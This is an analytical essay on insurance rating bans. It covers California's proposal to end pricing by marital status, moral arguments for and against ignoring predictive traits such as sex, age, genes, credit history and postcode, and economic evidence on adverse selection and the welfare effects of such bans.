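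The commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had defended the regulation in that case. Two months later, on 16 September, he proposed to abolish it. According to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026), his reasons were that prices should reflect a driver's risk and that marital status is a private matter unrelated to driving.

As a claim about the data, this is hard to reconcile with the department's own practice. For thirty years the department has approved marital status as having a substantial relationship to losses, and it checks each insurer's figures against past claims. If marital status did not help predict driving risk, Proposition 103 would already have excluded it. Lara's proposal makes more sense as a claim about what drivers should be held responsible for. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, said that premiums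 should depend on "factors within a person's control", according to an article republished by Consumer Watchdog. That argument fits marriage imperfectly, since people have more control over whether they marry than over their age, but it fits widowhood much better. Texas and Rhode Island allow pricing by marital status, but in 2025 both forbade insurers to raise a customer's price solely because a spouse had died.

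Insurers oppose the change. InsuranceNewsNet's *Could marital status be the next insurance rating factor to fall?* (2026) describes a dispute between people who want prices to follow driving behaviour and insurers who want to keep a factor that many states still permit. Farmers had joined the *Ison* case to defend the regulation, and faced a separate lawsuit over its use of marital status. Montana's insurance commissioner called such bans government overreach when defending his own state's repeal. The proposal was still pending in mid-November, when the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026) listed its announcement but no final rule.

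### How uneven the bans are, and what might explain them

*Towards a Universal Framework for Insurance Anti-Discrimination Laws*, by Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz, is the fullest survey of American law on the subject. It covers the laws of all fifty states and the District of Columbia as of 2012, for nine customer characteristics in five lines of insurance. The rules vary by state, characteristic and line, and not every state forbids using even race in every line. The flat bans that actuaries describe are in state rating laws, and a state can have a strict ban for car insurance and no comparable one for disability insurance.

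Some of the differences between types of insurance look odd. States restricted pricing more in car and property insurance than in health, life or disability insurance, where the stakes for a customer can be higher. Many laws let health insurers use sex but limited its use by car insurers. Health insurers could not use genetic information, but its use in other types of insurance was almost unregulated.

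Avraham and colleagues argue that three factors explain much of why legislatures ban insurers from using some traits and not others. The first is whether the trait predicts losses in that line of insurance. If it doesn't, insurers have no reason to use it and legislatures seldom ban it, which is why sexual orientation hardly appears in car insurance law. The second is adverse selection. If a ban would let people with private knowledge of their own risk buy large amounts of cheap cover, legislatures tend not to impose one. The third is the degree to which society already considers discrimination based on that trait wrong.

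Genetic tests illustrate the second factor. A person who learns they carry a fatal mutation can buy a bigger life insurance policy, but has less opportunity to profit this way from health insurance obtained through an employer. As the theory predicts, the American ban on using genetic tests covers health insurance but not life insurance. Car insurance also fits the theory. Nearly every state requires drivers to buy it, so few customers will leave the market if insurers are forbidden to price by sex or marital status, and legislatures can be stricter.

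The Affordable Care Act's pricing rules, which took effect after the survey's data were collected, turned health insurance from one of the less restricted lines into perhaps the most restricted. Although health insurance had been a textbook case of adverse selection, Congress banned the variables and tried to contain the selection with subsidies and penalties. A legislature can therefore influence adverse selection as well as respond to it, which a single company cannot do.

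Race in life insurance is a harder case for the theory. In 1884 race strongly predicted deaths, which by the theory made it a likely subject for legislation. But buyers of life insurance could choose whether to buy and how much, so the risk of adverse selection was a reason not to restrict Prudential. The third factor must have outweighed that reason, and the theory does not set the weights in advance. The theory also runs some risk of circularity, since it is tempting to treat a ban as evidence that a society considers the trait illicit. The survey draws its evidence from inequalities outside insurance, which reduces that risk. It also sets aside differences between states, so its three factors cannot explain why Montana had a unisex law for 36 years and its neighbours did not.

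The reasons lawmakers give are no more uniform. Drivers can control neither their sex nor their age, and California bars insurers from using either, yet most states allow pricing by age. Frees and Huang suggest that people tolerate pricing by age because everyone passes through every stage of life and so pays both the high and the low prices. Race and the Huntington's mutation, by contrast, stay with a person for life. That explains some of the difference in treatment, but not why American insurance law treats sex very differently from race.

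Insurers have sometimes chosen not to use a predictive variable even when no ban applied. Avraham and colleagues note that many car and life insurers ignored occupation, although it predicts claims and is easy to check, and that long-term care insurers generally ignored sex, although women cost them considerably more. They attribute this partly to fear of a backlash from the public or regulators, and note that smaller and newer companies have been more willing to try new variables. Such restraint does not always last. In 2013 Genworth, a leading seller of long-term care insurance, began charging single women more than single men for new policies, and competitors followed.

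## Moral arguments for and against giving up an accurate prediction

European and American law treat women's longer lives in opposite ways. The EU's ban on pricing by sex covers life insurance, but employers' pension plans may still pay men and women different benefits when actuarial figures support it. American employers may not do that, but many states let life insurers charge women less. In *Discrimination and insurance*, Avraham (2018) uses this contrast to argue that legislators still lack a settled principle. Someone deciding whether a model should ignore a signal therefore can't find the reason in the statutes and has to look at the moral arguments directly.

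Most people would allow insurers to use some of sex, age, genes, credit history and postcode, but not others. A moral argument that would rule out all five, or allow all five, is therefore probably too broad.

### Paying for what one cannot control

It seems unfair to charge people more for something they cannot control. Nobody controls their sex, genes or age, so on this view insurers should not price by them. Credit history is a mixed case, since some people miss payments through carelessness and others through illness. Postcode is mixed too, because a family can in principle move, but a poor family may have few places to go.

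Avraham concludes that being unable to change a trait is neither necessary nor sufficient to make discrimination wrong. He points out that the law protects religion even though people can change it, and that blind people are not allowed to drive even though they did not choose to be blind.

Age is the most awkward case for the principle that nobody should pay more for something they cannot control, because most American states allow insurers to price by age. The usual defence, that everyone passes through every age, changes the principle to one about what people pay *over a lifetime*. Age pricing fits even this version only roughly, since someone who learns to drive at 50 never pays the teenager's price, and someone who gives up driving at 25 may pay little else. But most drivers drive for decades, so the differences largely even out.

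The revised principle would still rule out more predictions than most of its supporters would want. Because people generally don't choose to get cancer, a life insurer would have to ignore a terminal diagnosis, and it would then sell large policies to dying people at the ordinary price.

If a law lowers the price for young men, young women pay more, and they did not choose their sex either. Lack of control over a trait is a reason to relieve one group of a higher price, but it does not show why another group should cover the difference. A defender of the law must add that people ought to share the effects of bad luck, which is a claim about what insurance is for.

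### Treating people as individuals

In *Differences that make a difference*, a well-qualified young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children tells an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" One can generalize her complaint into an argument that insurers should not price by a group's average, because doing so violates people's right to be treated as individuals.

A careful 18-year-old man could make the same complaint about his car insurance, and so could a careful driver in a postcode with many crashes or a driver who had one crash and has been cautious since. Like the similar argument in *Manhart*, this one would rule out every risk class if nothing limited it.

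The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation by arguing that any prediction about a person relies on what happened to other people who resemble them in some way, so generalising cannot by itself make a prediction objectionable. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he gives the example of buying a sports car and having his insurer charge him for the risk-taking of most sports-car owners, although he does not share it and could prove it. Most people accept this as a fact of life. Schauer adds that treating everyone equally is itself a generalisation, which ignores real differences and "consequently comes at a price".

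Schauer rejected generalisations with poor evidence behind them, and he warned that people overuse race because it is so easy to see. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) quotes him describing bans on sex discrimination as "mandated underuse" of generalisations about sex, to make up for people's tendency to exaggerate them. That is a good reason to restrain a recruiter or a police officer, but a weaker reason to restrain a pricing model. The model estimates from past claims how much weight sex should have, so if the data are sound, there is no exaggeration to correct.

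In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson distinguishes two meanings of "treating someone as an individual". One is to decide case by case, using detailed information, as the football manager Harry Redknapp reputedly did with his players' training. In that sense, an insurer that tracks how hard each customer brakes treats people more individually than one that goes by age, so the argument for treating people as individuals favours collecting more data.

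The other meaning is moral. Eidelson thinks individuality matters because people have autonomy, the capacity to shape their own lives. Respecting their autonomy means paying attention to evidence of the choices they have made, but he argues that this respect "never requires excluding true and relevant facts". On this view, an insurer would fail to respect a young man if it charged him the average male price and refused to look at his clean record, but not if it used both his sex and his record. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that statistical discrimination is compatible with treating people as individuals, since even evidence about one person depends on generalisations.

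If they are right, this argument supports adding information about what each customer has done, but not suppressing any of the five variables.

### Making an earlier wrong worse

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman asks what an insurer should do about a customer whose risk is high because someone wronged her. Hellman's example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Amy is more likely than other women to die in the coming year, even if she leaves him, so a life insurer that priced her risk accurately would charge her more.

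Hellman argues that this would compound the injustice. An actor compounds an injustice when it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and makes the resulting harm worse. This is a moral reason against the action, though other reasons may outweigh it. Hellman thinks Amy's insurer should charge her the ordinary price and spread the cost over all its customers. An insurer that did so alone might lose customers to its rivals, so she suggests a law may be necessary. By one count she cites, 42 US states prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. Her reason for such laws would hold even if a surcharge did not deter any victims from seeking help.

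Better data would not help Amy, because her risk is real. Hellman thinks researchers have focused on injustice that makes data inaccurate and neglected injustice whose effects show up in accurate data.

Hellman's argument against compounding injustice gives little reason to make insurers ignore sex, since women's longer lives are not an injustice and young men do not crash because someone wronged them. It gives no reason to make them ignore age. A harmful gene is a misfortune, and Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. The argument has more force against using credit history and postcode. In one of her examples, employers turn Darnell away because he is Black, which leaves him with low pay and poor credit. A lender who stops using income and uses credit history, health and marital status instead may still be penalising him for the effects of the same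 discrimination. The argument is therefore much stronger against credit history, which most American states let car insurers use, than against sex, which the EU bars insurers from using.

Eidelson replies with a hypothetical case in which a state refuses a prisoner early release because a personality test shows that he is prone to violence, a trait he developed because someone abused him as a child. The state uses the test regardless of where the trait came from, and would use it even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson sees no special wrong here. The state owes the prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous. Using the history of abuse *itself* as a variable is different, because it may express a kind of acceptance of the abuse.

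This suggests testing whether the variable would still be useful if the injustice had never happened. A leaking roof would still lead to claims, regardless of who neglected the neighbourhood. But if unfair treatment is the reason race predicts early death, race would be a much weaker predictor without that treatment. On Eidelson's view, the objection therefore applies to race and to a history of abuse, but not to most of the ordinary variables that correlate with them.

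Others think Hellman has found a real duty but described it wrongly. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the same intuitions better. Under this duty, an insurer would have to ask how badly off the customer is and why, rather than why a variable predicts claims, as Hellman's duty requires. Lippert-Rasmussen's version seems easier to defend, since it is hard to see why a surcharge should matter less to Amy if it rests on a fact unrelated to the injustice she suffered. But it supports helping people like Amy in general more than ignoring any particular variable.

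### Insult and low standing

Some classifications insult people by marking their group as inferior, which is wrong. Charging people more because of their race does this in a society with a long history of racial contempt, so insurers should not do it, however accurate their figures are. Hellman thinks openly classifying people by race or sex is more likely to demean them than a neutral rule that happens to burden the same group.

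Whether a price insults anyone depends heavily on context. Few people would take the surcharge on young men to mean that men are inferior. Free roadside assistance for women only, one of Avraham's examples, might demean women even though they gain from it, because it suggests that they cannot change a tyre. Using age or genes is less demeaning when it only raises a price. A poor credit score may imply that someone is irresponsible, and pricing by postcode can insult a group if everyone knows that the group lives there. Avraham adds that refusing to sell to a group is usually worse than charging it more.

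The best reply is that using a statistic need not express any attitude. As Eidelson says of the life insurer in Hellman's example, someone can condemn abuse and still recognise that it affects risk. He nevertheless thinks victims may reasonably take the insurer's decision as acceptance of abuse, especially if they already suspect that powerful people do not take it seriously. The reply is more convincing for a variable hidden among a hundred others than for one printed on the application form.

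A group's low standing can also be harmful without any insult. Eidelson uses the term patterned inequality for inequality that follows a visible trait such as race. Suppose Black applicants have on average had fewer chances to learn a skill, and employers who cannot easily observe the skill use race to predict it. Black workers who expect to be rejected then have less reason to learn the skill, so the correlation gets stronger. Segregation makes this worse by concentrating the losses in the same families and neighbourhoods. Accurate decisions help to maintain the pattern, which is a reason to restrain them. That reason would apply even if an employer knew exactly how well each applicant would perform, and even if the pattern had arisen innocently.

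Insurance can contribute to the same kind of cycle. Frees and Huang quote an account of redlining, the practice of refusing to insure whole districts, often those where many Black people lived. Without insurance, a neighbourhood became riskier for banks to lend in, so fewer people invested there and it declined further.

The argument from patterned inequality supports restricting the use of postcode and credit history where they widen the gap between racial groups. For sex, the argument's strength depends on which sex loses. A pension that pays women less each month may add to an existing disadvantage, while a surcharge on young male drivers does not. The argument hardly applies to age, or to genes, since people with the Huntington's mutation do not form a visible group.

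If a ban on using a variable is meant to change the pattern, the same aim would also support charging a disadvantaged group less than its expected cost, which many supporters of a ban would not accept. Eidelson accepts the parallel in employment and education, where he thinks anti-discrimination rules and affirmative action partly serve the same purpose.

The argument also depends on whether suppressing the prediction reduces the inequality. Eidelson describes a bank that relaxes accurate lending rules to help Black borrowers, many of whom then default and lose their homes. In insurance, cheap cover for houses on a flood plain might keep poor families in danger.

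### Discouraging useful acts and rewarding care

Congress worried that genetic pricing would discourage people from getting tested. This suggests a general argument that insurers should not price by a fact if doing so discourages people from doing something valuable and that loss is greater than the benefit of accurate prices. Avraham thinks this argument could justify banning genetic pricing even if such pricing is otherwise fair and the ban causes some adverse selection.

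This argument does not apply to sex or age, because pricing by them does not discourage any useful act. It also gives little support to banning the use of family history, since people cannot change their family history. That may help explain why Britain, Canada and Australia restrict the use of test results but let insurers ask about relatives. The American ban on using family history in health insurance needs some further justification. Pricing by credit history might discourage people from declaring bankruptcy when it would be sensible, and pricing by postcode might discourage them from moving to a struggling area, but both effects are speculative.

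Almost any surcharge discourages something useful. Drivers who know that a claim will raise their premium may not report a small crash, yet few people want to forbid pricing by past claims. Anyone who opposes an insurer's practice because it deters useful behavior therefore needs evidence of how many people it would deter and what would be lost. The objection also holds only if customers know which facts the insurer uses.

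Prices can also encourage people to take care, as a surcharge for speeding tickets may. Making insurers ignore the variable removes that incentive, so they should keep using it. Frees and Huang mention discounts for sprinklers and for not smoking. Green (2026), in *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling*, reports a similar argument that pricing each home's risk more precisely gives owners a stronger reason to replace a roof or clear vegetation. The economist Judson Boomhower told Green that this benefit comes with a real downside.

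Drivers cannot change their sex, age or genes by taking more care. A high price may still persuade an 18-year-old man to drive less or wait a year, so there is some safety argument for charging it. A discount for good credit rewards paying bills on time, which may not improve anyone's driving. Pricing by postcode does little to reward care, because a homeowner who clears the brush around their house is still in the same postcode as a neighbour who does not, so it would be better to record whether the brush has been cleared.

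The argument from care is therefore strongest for variables that few people want to ban. It is closely related to the argument from control, because insurers can use prices to reward customers only for what they can change.

### Sharing burdens, and who should pay for it

Most other countries call medical cover sickness insurance, and it covers sick people. In *Protect the Sick*, the political scientist Stone (2011) wrote that American insurers instead try to avoid the sick and cover the healthy, a logic she called perverse. Her criticism points to an argument from solidarity. Some insurance exists so that everyone can afford a basic need, and insurers should not sort those customers by risk, because sorting makes cover most expensive for the people who need it most.

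PNHP, an American doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reproduces an example from the economist Uwe Reinhardt. Healthy people pay $2,450 a year in one pool, while sicker people pay $6,600 in another. If the groups were the same size, everyone in a single pool would pay $4,525, so each healthy person would pay $2,075 more.

Reinhardt says the purpose of any insurance is to move the burden from the unlucky to the lucky. This description blurs the difference between pooling equal risks and having healthy people pay for people already known to be ill. Solidarity requires the further claim that being at high risk is itself bad luck that others should share.

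The solidarity argument depends more on the kind of insurance than on the variable. It rules out using any of the five variables in health insurance, but perhaps none of them in travel insurance. Avraham regards health insurance as close to a basic right and travel insurance as an ordinary product, and he leaves open where life, disability and car insurance belong. Applied strictly, the argument would also stop health insurers from charging smokers more. Where people need a car to work, it might even stop car insurers from charging more after a crash. Most people would not go that far, and they return to whether people can control a risk when deciding which risks everyone should share.

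Whether a commercial insurer has this purpose is also debatable. Frees and Huang contrast a company owned by shareholders, whose pool is in effect a set of separate contracts, with farmers who join together to rebuild a member's barn after a fire. Customers own a mutual insurer, so one might expect it to share risks more widely, but Frees and Huang know of no study that shows whether it does.

Opponents of a ban object that it is unfair because it makes low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones regardless of what either can afford, so some poor people end up paying for richer ones. In the mixed fund described earlier, the safer driver who pays £200 too much might be a cleaner, and the riskier driver might be a surgeon.

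Banning a predictor makes some customers pay for others, and how serious that is depends on the variable. A ban on credit scoring probably moves money from richer to poorer drivers overall, since people with good credit tend to have more money. A ban on pricing car insurance by sex makes young women pay for young men, which is hard to defend as help for the disadvantaged. Ignoring age in health insurance makes young workers pay for older people, who often have more savings. Few people have the Huntington's mutation, so ignoring it may cost other customers very little each, unless people with the mutation buy unusually large policies. Whether a ban on pricing by postcode moves money towards richer or poorer customers depends on where each group lives.

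People who say that low-risk customers "subsidise" others assume that those customers were entitled to the lower price. But the actuarially fair price, and with it the safer driver's claim to pay £400, depends on what insurers happen to record. Like the Supreme Court's reply about subsidies in *Manhart*, this point weakens the claim that people have a right to accurate prices. It does not address the difficulty for the cleaner, who still has to find the extra £200.

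A government could avoid that problem by leaving prices alone and using tax money to help disadvantaged people. Unlike a ban on a rating variable, this help can take account of income. Avraham imagines a minority neighbourhood where government neglect has led to high crime and therefore to high property insurance premiums. He doubts that insurers and their other customers should bear the cost of lowering those premiums, and suggests that the government might reimburse insurers for charging the neighbourhood the same price as others. He notes that nobody asks a grocer to sell milk to minorities below cost. He thinks insurers might be treated differently because they are unusually powerful, and because governments protect them from competition and often require people to buy their products.

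Eidelson raises a similar doubt about hiring rules, which mostly help people who nearly qualify for the job. An employer might help the worst off more by hiring as it pleases and giving them the money it saves.

The tax argument is financially sound, but it compares an actual ban with a payment that a legislature may never approve. A payment also wouldn't resolve every complaint. A Black customer who received a cheque to cover a racial surcharge would still have been singled out by race. Someone afraid of a genetic test might not trust the government to keep paying. Direct payments are a good alternative when people object that accurate prices leave poor people worse off, but not when they object to the classification itself.

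### Which arguments also apply to proxies

Whether an insurer may go on using proxy variables after it drops a protected attribute depends on why the attribute was objectionable.

| Argument for suppression | Direct use of the trait | Use of a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Condemns sex and genes, and age unless lifetime costs even out | Condemns proxies that customers cannot realistically change, such as height |
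| Individual treatment | Allows it if the insurer also considers the person's own record | Allows it on the same condition |
| Compounding injustice | Condemns race and a history of abuse | Hellman objects when past injustice explains the correlation; Eidelson mostly does not |
| Insult | Condemns race, and sometimes sex | Seldom condemns it, unless people recognise the proxy as a stand-in for the group |
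| Patterned inequality | Condemns it when it worsens a group's low standing | Condemns any variable with that effect, even one that causes claims |
| Deterrence | Condemns genetic test results | Condemns proxies that reveal the test or its result |
| Solidarity | Condemns all sorting by risk, in insurance that meets a basic need | Condemns it equally |

Insult is the clearest example of an objection that applies mainly to using a trait directly. The objections about control and deterrence also apply to some proxies, but someone has to check each proxy separately. For instance, a man can buy a car with a smaller engine, but he can't become shorter. If a model guesses his sex from hundreds of small purchases, he has no practical way to avoid the surcharge, even though he chose every purchase.

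Some writers argue that using proxies can be wrong whatever the insurer intends. Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, argues that both direct and indirect discrimination can deny people the freedom to decide how to live without traits such as skin colour counting against them. Avraham finds it unclear whether a real difference in death rates would count as this kind of irrelevant burden. Sloan and Warner (2019), in *The Proxy Problem*, extend the concern beyond protected groups, because proxies let one part of a person's life affect another that seems unconnected, as when a missed loan payment makes car insurance more expensive.

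The reason for a ban therefore determines how much of the signal an engineer has to remove. Suppose a car insurer deletes race from its model but still charges more in areas with heavy traffic, where more Black drivers live. If the objection to pricing by race was that it is insulting, deleting race is probably enough. If the objection was that race should not stand in for other facts, the insurer must also ensure that the weight on traffic reflects only crashes caused by traffic. If the objection was to patterned inequality, even a correct weight may be too high, and the insurer may have to charge drivers on quiet roads more than they cost to insure.

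## What a ban costs and who pays

A ban on a rating variable affects both the accuracy of prices and the welfare of customers, which people often treat as the same thing. The ban can never make prices more accurate, but it can leave customers better off even if every price becomes less accurate.

Before a ban, an insurer can use its own past claims to estimate how much accuracy it would lose. It fits one model with the variable and another without it, then compares how well they predict the claims of customers whose data was not used to fit either model. The cost to customers is harder to estimate because it depends on how they respond when prices change.

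### Why a less accurate price can be a better deal

Suppose each person has an even chance of turning out to be a type who costs an insurer £200 a year or a type who costs £800. If insurers classify customers by type, each person will pay £200 or £800, but if the law forbids it, everyone will pay £500. Losses average £500 per person either way. The ban makes every price wrong by £300, so the mean squared pricing error is 300², or 90,000 squared pounds.

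Someone who doesn't yet know their type faces a gamble under classification and a fixed price under the ban. The average payment is £500 either way. A risk-averse person prefers a fixed price to a gamble with the same average, so they will prefer the ban.

How much they prefer it depends on the size of the gap. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that people value money by its logarithm, so each extra pound matters less than the one before. On that assumption, someone with £20,000 to spend would give up only about £2 a year to avoid the gamble. If the two costs were £2,000 and £8,000, as they might be for medical care, the same person would give up about £300. Making the gap ten times as large makes avoiding the gamble more than a hundred times as valuable, which is one reason to expect bans to do more good in health insurance than in car insurance.

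Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, illustrates the general principle that information can benefit one trader without benefiting the community. In his imaginary economy, people own only corn, and each person will have 200 units next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. Someone who secretly learns that next year will be good can sell their claims to bad-year corn at the going price and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and everyone still has 200 units.

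Information can leave people worse off. If people own different amounts of the corn that would be available in a good year and in a bad year, learning which year is coming before they can trade makes some richer and others poorer, and nobody can insure against an outcome that is already known. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

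An insurer that discovers a new rating variable can take low-risk customers from its rivals, but once every insurer has the variable, total claims may cost as much as before. Customers meanwhile face reclassification risk, the risk that new information will move them into a more expensive class. A ban on pricing by health protects a newly diagnosed patient from a higher premium next year, whereas an ordinary one-year health policy pays only this year's medical bills.

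Hirshleifer's conclusion needs adjusting when people can use information to change what happens. A genetic test may lead to earlier treatment, and a surcharge may persuade a driver to slow down. The possible loss of these benefits is a reason against a ban.

The argument also works best for people who don't yet know their type. A healthy 30-year-old may develop heart disease, so she has something to gain from a rule that makes her pay more now. A 65-year-old man buying a pension already knows his sex, and a unisex price costs him money. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, point out that we can still regard the unisex rule as insurance if we imagine people choosing it before they knew their sex. But nobody makes that choice, so this is closer to the moral argument for sharing bad luck than to an estimate of what customers would pay.

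### What happens when low-risk customers can leave

Now suppose people know their risk type and can go without insurance. Everyone has £20,000 and could lose £8,000 of it. The chance is 1 in 40 for low-risk people and 1 in 10 for high-risk people, so their expected losses are still £200 and £800. With the same logarithmic preferences, a low-risk person would pay up to about £254 for full cover.

The low-risk people leave at £500, so the insurer is left with customers who cost £800 each and has to charge them £800. High-risk people pay what they would have paid without the ban, while low-risk people lose cover that was worth £54 more to them than it cost to provide. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014), a survey of the theory, describes this as a loss of efficiency without any benefit to the people at high risk.

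The result depends on the share of people at high risk. If it is 5% instead of half, the single price is £230 and low-risk people stay. Each low-risk person pays £30 more than under classification, and each high-risk person pays £570 less. With these preferences, low-risk people start to leave once the high-risk share passes about 9%. Anyone planning a ban should estimate both that share and how much extra low-risk people will pay.

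If there are many types of customer, they may leave in stages. Suppose expected costs are spread evenly from zero to £1,000, and each person will pay up to 20% more than their own expected cost. An insurer that charges everyone £500 loses every customer whose expected cost is below £417. Those who remain cost £708 on average, so the insurer raises its price to £708 and more people leave. This stops at a price of about £857, with 29% of people still insured. Dionne and Rothschild also give conditions for what economists call a death spiral, in which no price covers the costs of the people willing to pay it and the whole market disappears.

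A ban can reduce the number of people insured and still increase the expected losses that insurance covers. Suppose 100 people have expected losses of £200 each and another 100 have expected losses of £800 each. If insurers charge each group its own expected cost and half of each group buys, insurance covers £50,000 of expected losses. If a ban leads insurers to charge everyone £720, and 10 low-risk and 65 high-risk people buy, the number insured falls from 100 to 75 but the expected losses covered rise to £54,000. In 2008, Thomas proposed that policymakers judge rules by this total, which he called loss coverage. It weights every pound of expected loss equally, so it gives more weight to covering a high-risk person than a low-risk one.

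### Sorting customers without asking about their risk

Insurers can also respond to a ban by changing what they sell. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) shows that a single policy for everyone can't last in a market where insurers can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones but can choose both the price and the amount of cover. A rival can always offer slightly less cover at a lower price, which attracts low-risk customers but not high-risk ones.

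High-risk and low-risk people therefore end up with different policies. In the example above, high-risk people buy full cover for £800. Low-risk people can buy cover at their own fair rate, but only for just under £1,600 of the £8,000 loss, at a premium of about £39. If that policy covered any more, high-risk people would choose it over full cover at £800. A low-risk person still bears most of the loss and is about £32 a year worse off than with full cover at £200, and high-risk people are no better off as a result.

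Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that when high-risk people are few, the market may never settle. Rivals can draw customers away from the pair of policies by offering a single policy that both types prefer, but other rivals can then draw customers away from that policy. Later economists avoided this result by assuming that insurers foresee how rivals will react. In some of their models, the low-risk policy can subsidise the high-risk one, so a ban can transfer some money to high-risk people as well as reducing cover.

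In 1986 Crocker and Snow showed that if insurers can observe a trait at no cost, a government can always find a set of taxes and subsidies that does better than banning use of the trait. In the example, if the two groups are the same size, the government can let insurers classify, charge each low-risk person a £10 tax on full cover and use the money to cut the high-risk price by £10. Low-risk people then pay £210 for full cover and are about £22 better off than under the ban. High-risk people pay £790 instead of £800, so both groups gain.

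In *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011), Casey Rothschild extended the result to traits that cost money to observe. He also proposed a simpler scheme than taxing each policy. Everyone would buy basic cover at one price, and insurers could classify customers only for additional cover.

This argument, like the earlier proposal to help disadvantaged people with tax money, compares an actual ban with a policy that a legislature may never pass. Dionne and Rothschild themselves recommend "extreme caution", because a government may not know how large a subsidy the ban provides, especially when genetic testing is changing quickly. The theorem is also only about money and insurance coverage, so it does not address objections to the classification itself.

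### Why compulsory cover changes the result

If everyone must buy the same full cover, nobody can leave or choose a smaller policy, so a ban only moves money from low-risk people to high-risk people, as Dionne and Rothschild show. The requirement to buy and the fixed amount both matter. Most American drivers, for instance, must buy some car insurance but can often choose how much, so a ban may still lead some of them to buy less.

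The ban must also apply to every insurer, because even when cover is compulsory, low-risk customers can switch to a rival that still uses the variable. A manager who drops a variable when no law requires rivals to do the same should therefore expect to lose more customers than a study of a general ban would predict.

### Evidence from pensions and health insurance

Finkelstein and colleagues modelled how a ban on pricing by sex would affect British annuities, which turn retirement savings into an income for life. At the time, people with certain pension savings had to buy an annuity. The ban would favour women, since they live longer on average. The researchers included long-lived and short-lived customers in their model and fitted it to data on British annuitants.

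If everyone had to buy the same level, inflation-proof annuity, the rule would give each woman the equivalent of 7.1% of her retirement savings. If insurers could instead offer annuities whose payments start high and shrink with age, the gain could fall to between 2.1% and 4.1%, depending on how risk-averse customers were. People who expect to live long avoid such annuities, so insurers can sell them more cheaply to people who don't expect to, more of whom are men.

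The estimated loss of efficiency was less than 0.04% of savings. Actual British annuities were simpler than the ones in the model and mostly paid level amounts, so the researchers also modeled payments that could only grow or shrink at a constant rate. Under that restriction, women gained even less, between 1.3% and 2.9% of their savings, and the loss of efficiency rose to between 0.10% and 0.14%.

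The efficiency cost was also low largely because people had to buy. The researchers expected larger losses in a voluntary market, and Britain has since dropped the requirement. The study is therefore stronger evidence that insurers can undo part of a ban by changing their products than that a ban today would cost almost nothing.

In *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) compared the harm from adverse selection in health insurance with the harm from reclassification risk. They used three years of data on the insurance choices and medical claims of people covered by one large American employer to estimate how risk-averse those people were and how much of their spending was predictable. They then simulated a market in which 10,372 people aged 25 to 65 had to buy either a plan that covered about 90% of medical costs or one that covered about 60%.

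When insurers could not price by health, the generous 90% plan disappeared. Sicker people preferred it, which raised its price and drove out healthier people until everyone was in the 60% plan. A person with a steady income would have paid $619 a year to have the 90% plan at its average cost for the whole population. That amount is the harm from adverse selection, which occurred even though nobody could go uninsured.

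The researchers then simulated a market without the ban, where insurers could sort people into four health classes and charge each class a different price. More people bought the generous plan than under the ban. But a typical 25-year-old, facing 40 years of changing health and premiums, would have paid $3,082 a year to be in the market with the ban instead. In this simulation, the ban made prices less accurate and reduced the cover people bought, but left them much better off over their lives.

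The estimated $3,082 benefit of a ban assumes that income stays the same from age 25 to 65. People usually earn less when they are young and healthy, so health-based prices charge them less when they have less money, and the benefit of a ban is smaller when the model allows for this. The people in the sample had cover through a large employer and may differ from those who buy their own. The result supports a ban on pricing by health, which changes during life, more than a ban on pricing by sex, which most people know long before they buy insurance.

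Evidence from an actual market is less clear. In 2002, Buchmueller and DiNardo studied the effects of New York's ban on pricing by health risk in policies for individuals and small employers. Finkelstein and colleagues cite their work as showing that insurance coverage declined, while Dionne and Rothschild report that the share of people with insurance did not fall significantly but that people moved to less generous plans. "Coverage" can mean the number of people insured or the amount of insurance they have, so a cost estimate should report the two separately.

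### Reading prices after a unisex rule

European prices after a unisex rule can show which customers insurers expect to lose. Suppose an insurer charged men £600 and women £400 for the same car policy and sold equal numbers to each. If it expects to keep the same customers under a unisex rule, it should charge everyone about £500. If it charges £540, it may expect men to make up 70% of its customers. Or it may have raised its profit margin, so a researcher should compare the price change with changes in similar policies that the rule did not affect.

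Germany offers a relatively clean test. In 2006, years before the EU rule, it began requiring unisex prices for Riester pensions, its state-subsidised private pensions. Payments from these pensions are not allowed to fall over time, so insurers could not use the falling payments that weakened the ban in the British model. Sales figures are harder to interpret than prices, because men who saw the rule coming could buy early at the old price, and the resulting drop in later sales would look as if the rule had driven them away.

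Average premiums can also be misleading. If young men stop driving because insurance is expensive, or start because it has become cheaper, the mix of insured drivers changes, which affects the average separately from any change in quotes. Comparing quotes for the same driver before and after the rule avoids that problem, although insurers may also have given more weight to permitted factors that correlate with sex.

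### A ban that affects insurers and groups differently

A ban that binds every insurer may still affect them unequally. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Potential Unintended Impacts of Bias Mitigation in a Competitive Insurance Market*, simulated 1.5 million customers, half of whom had a trait that doubled their claims. The trait was more common in a group that regulators wanted to protect. Wang and Chen divided the customers among three insurers so that 75% of the first insurer's customers had the trait, 50% of the second's and 25% of the third's. Each insurer fitted a pricing model to its own customers.

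At the second insurer, the protected group paid 32% more than everyone else when the model could use the trait. A ban cut the difference to 16% but made prices much less accurate. Customers with the trait cost the insurer $681 on average and paid $515, while those without it cost $323 and paid $490.

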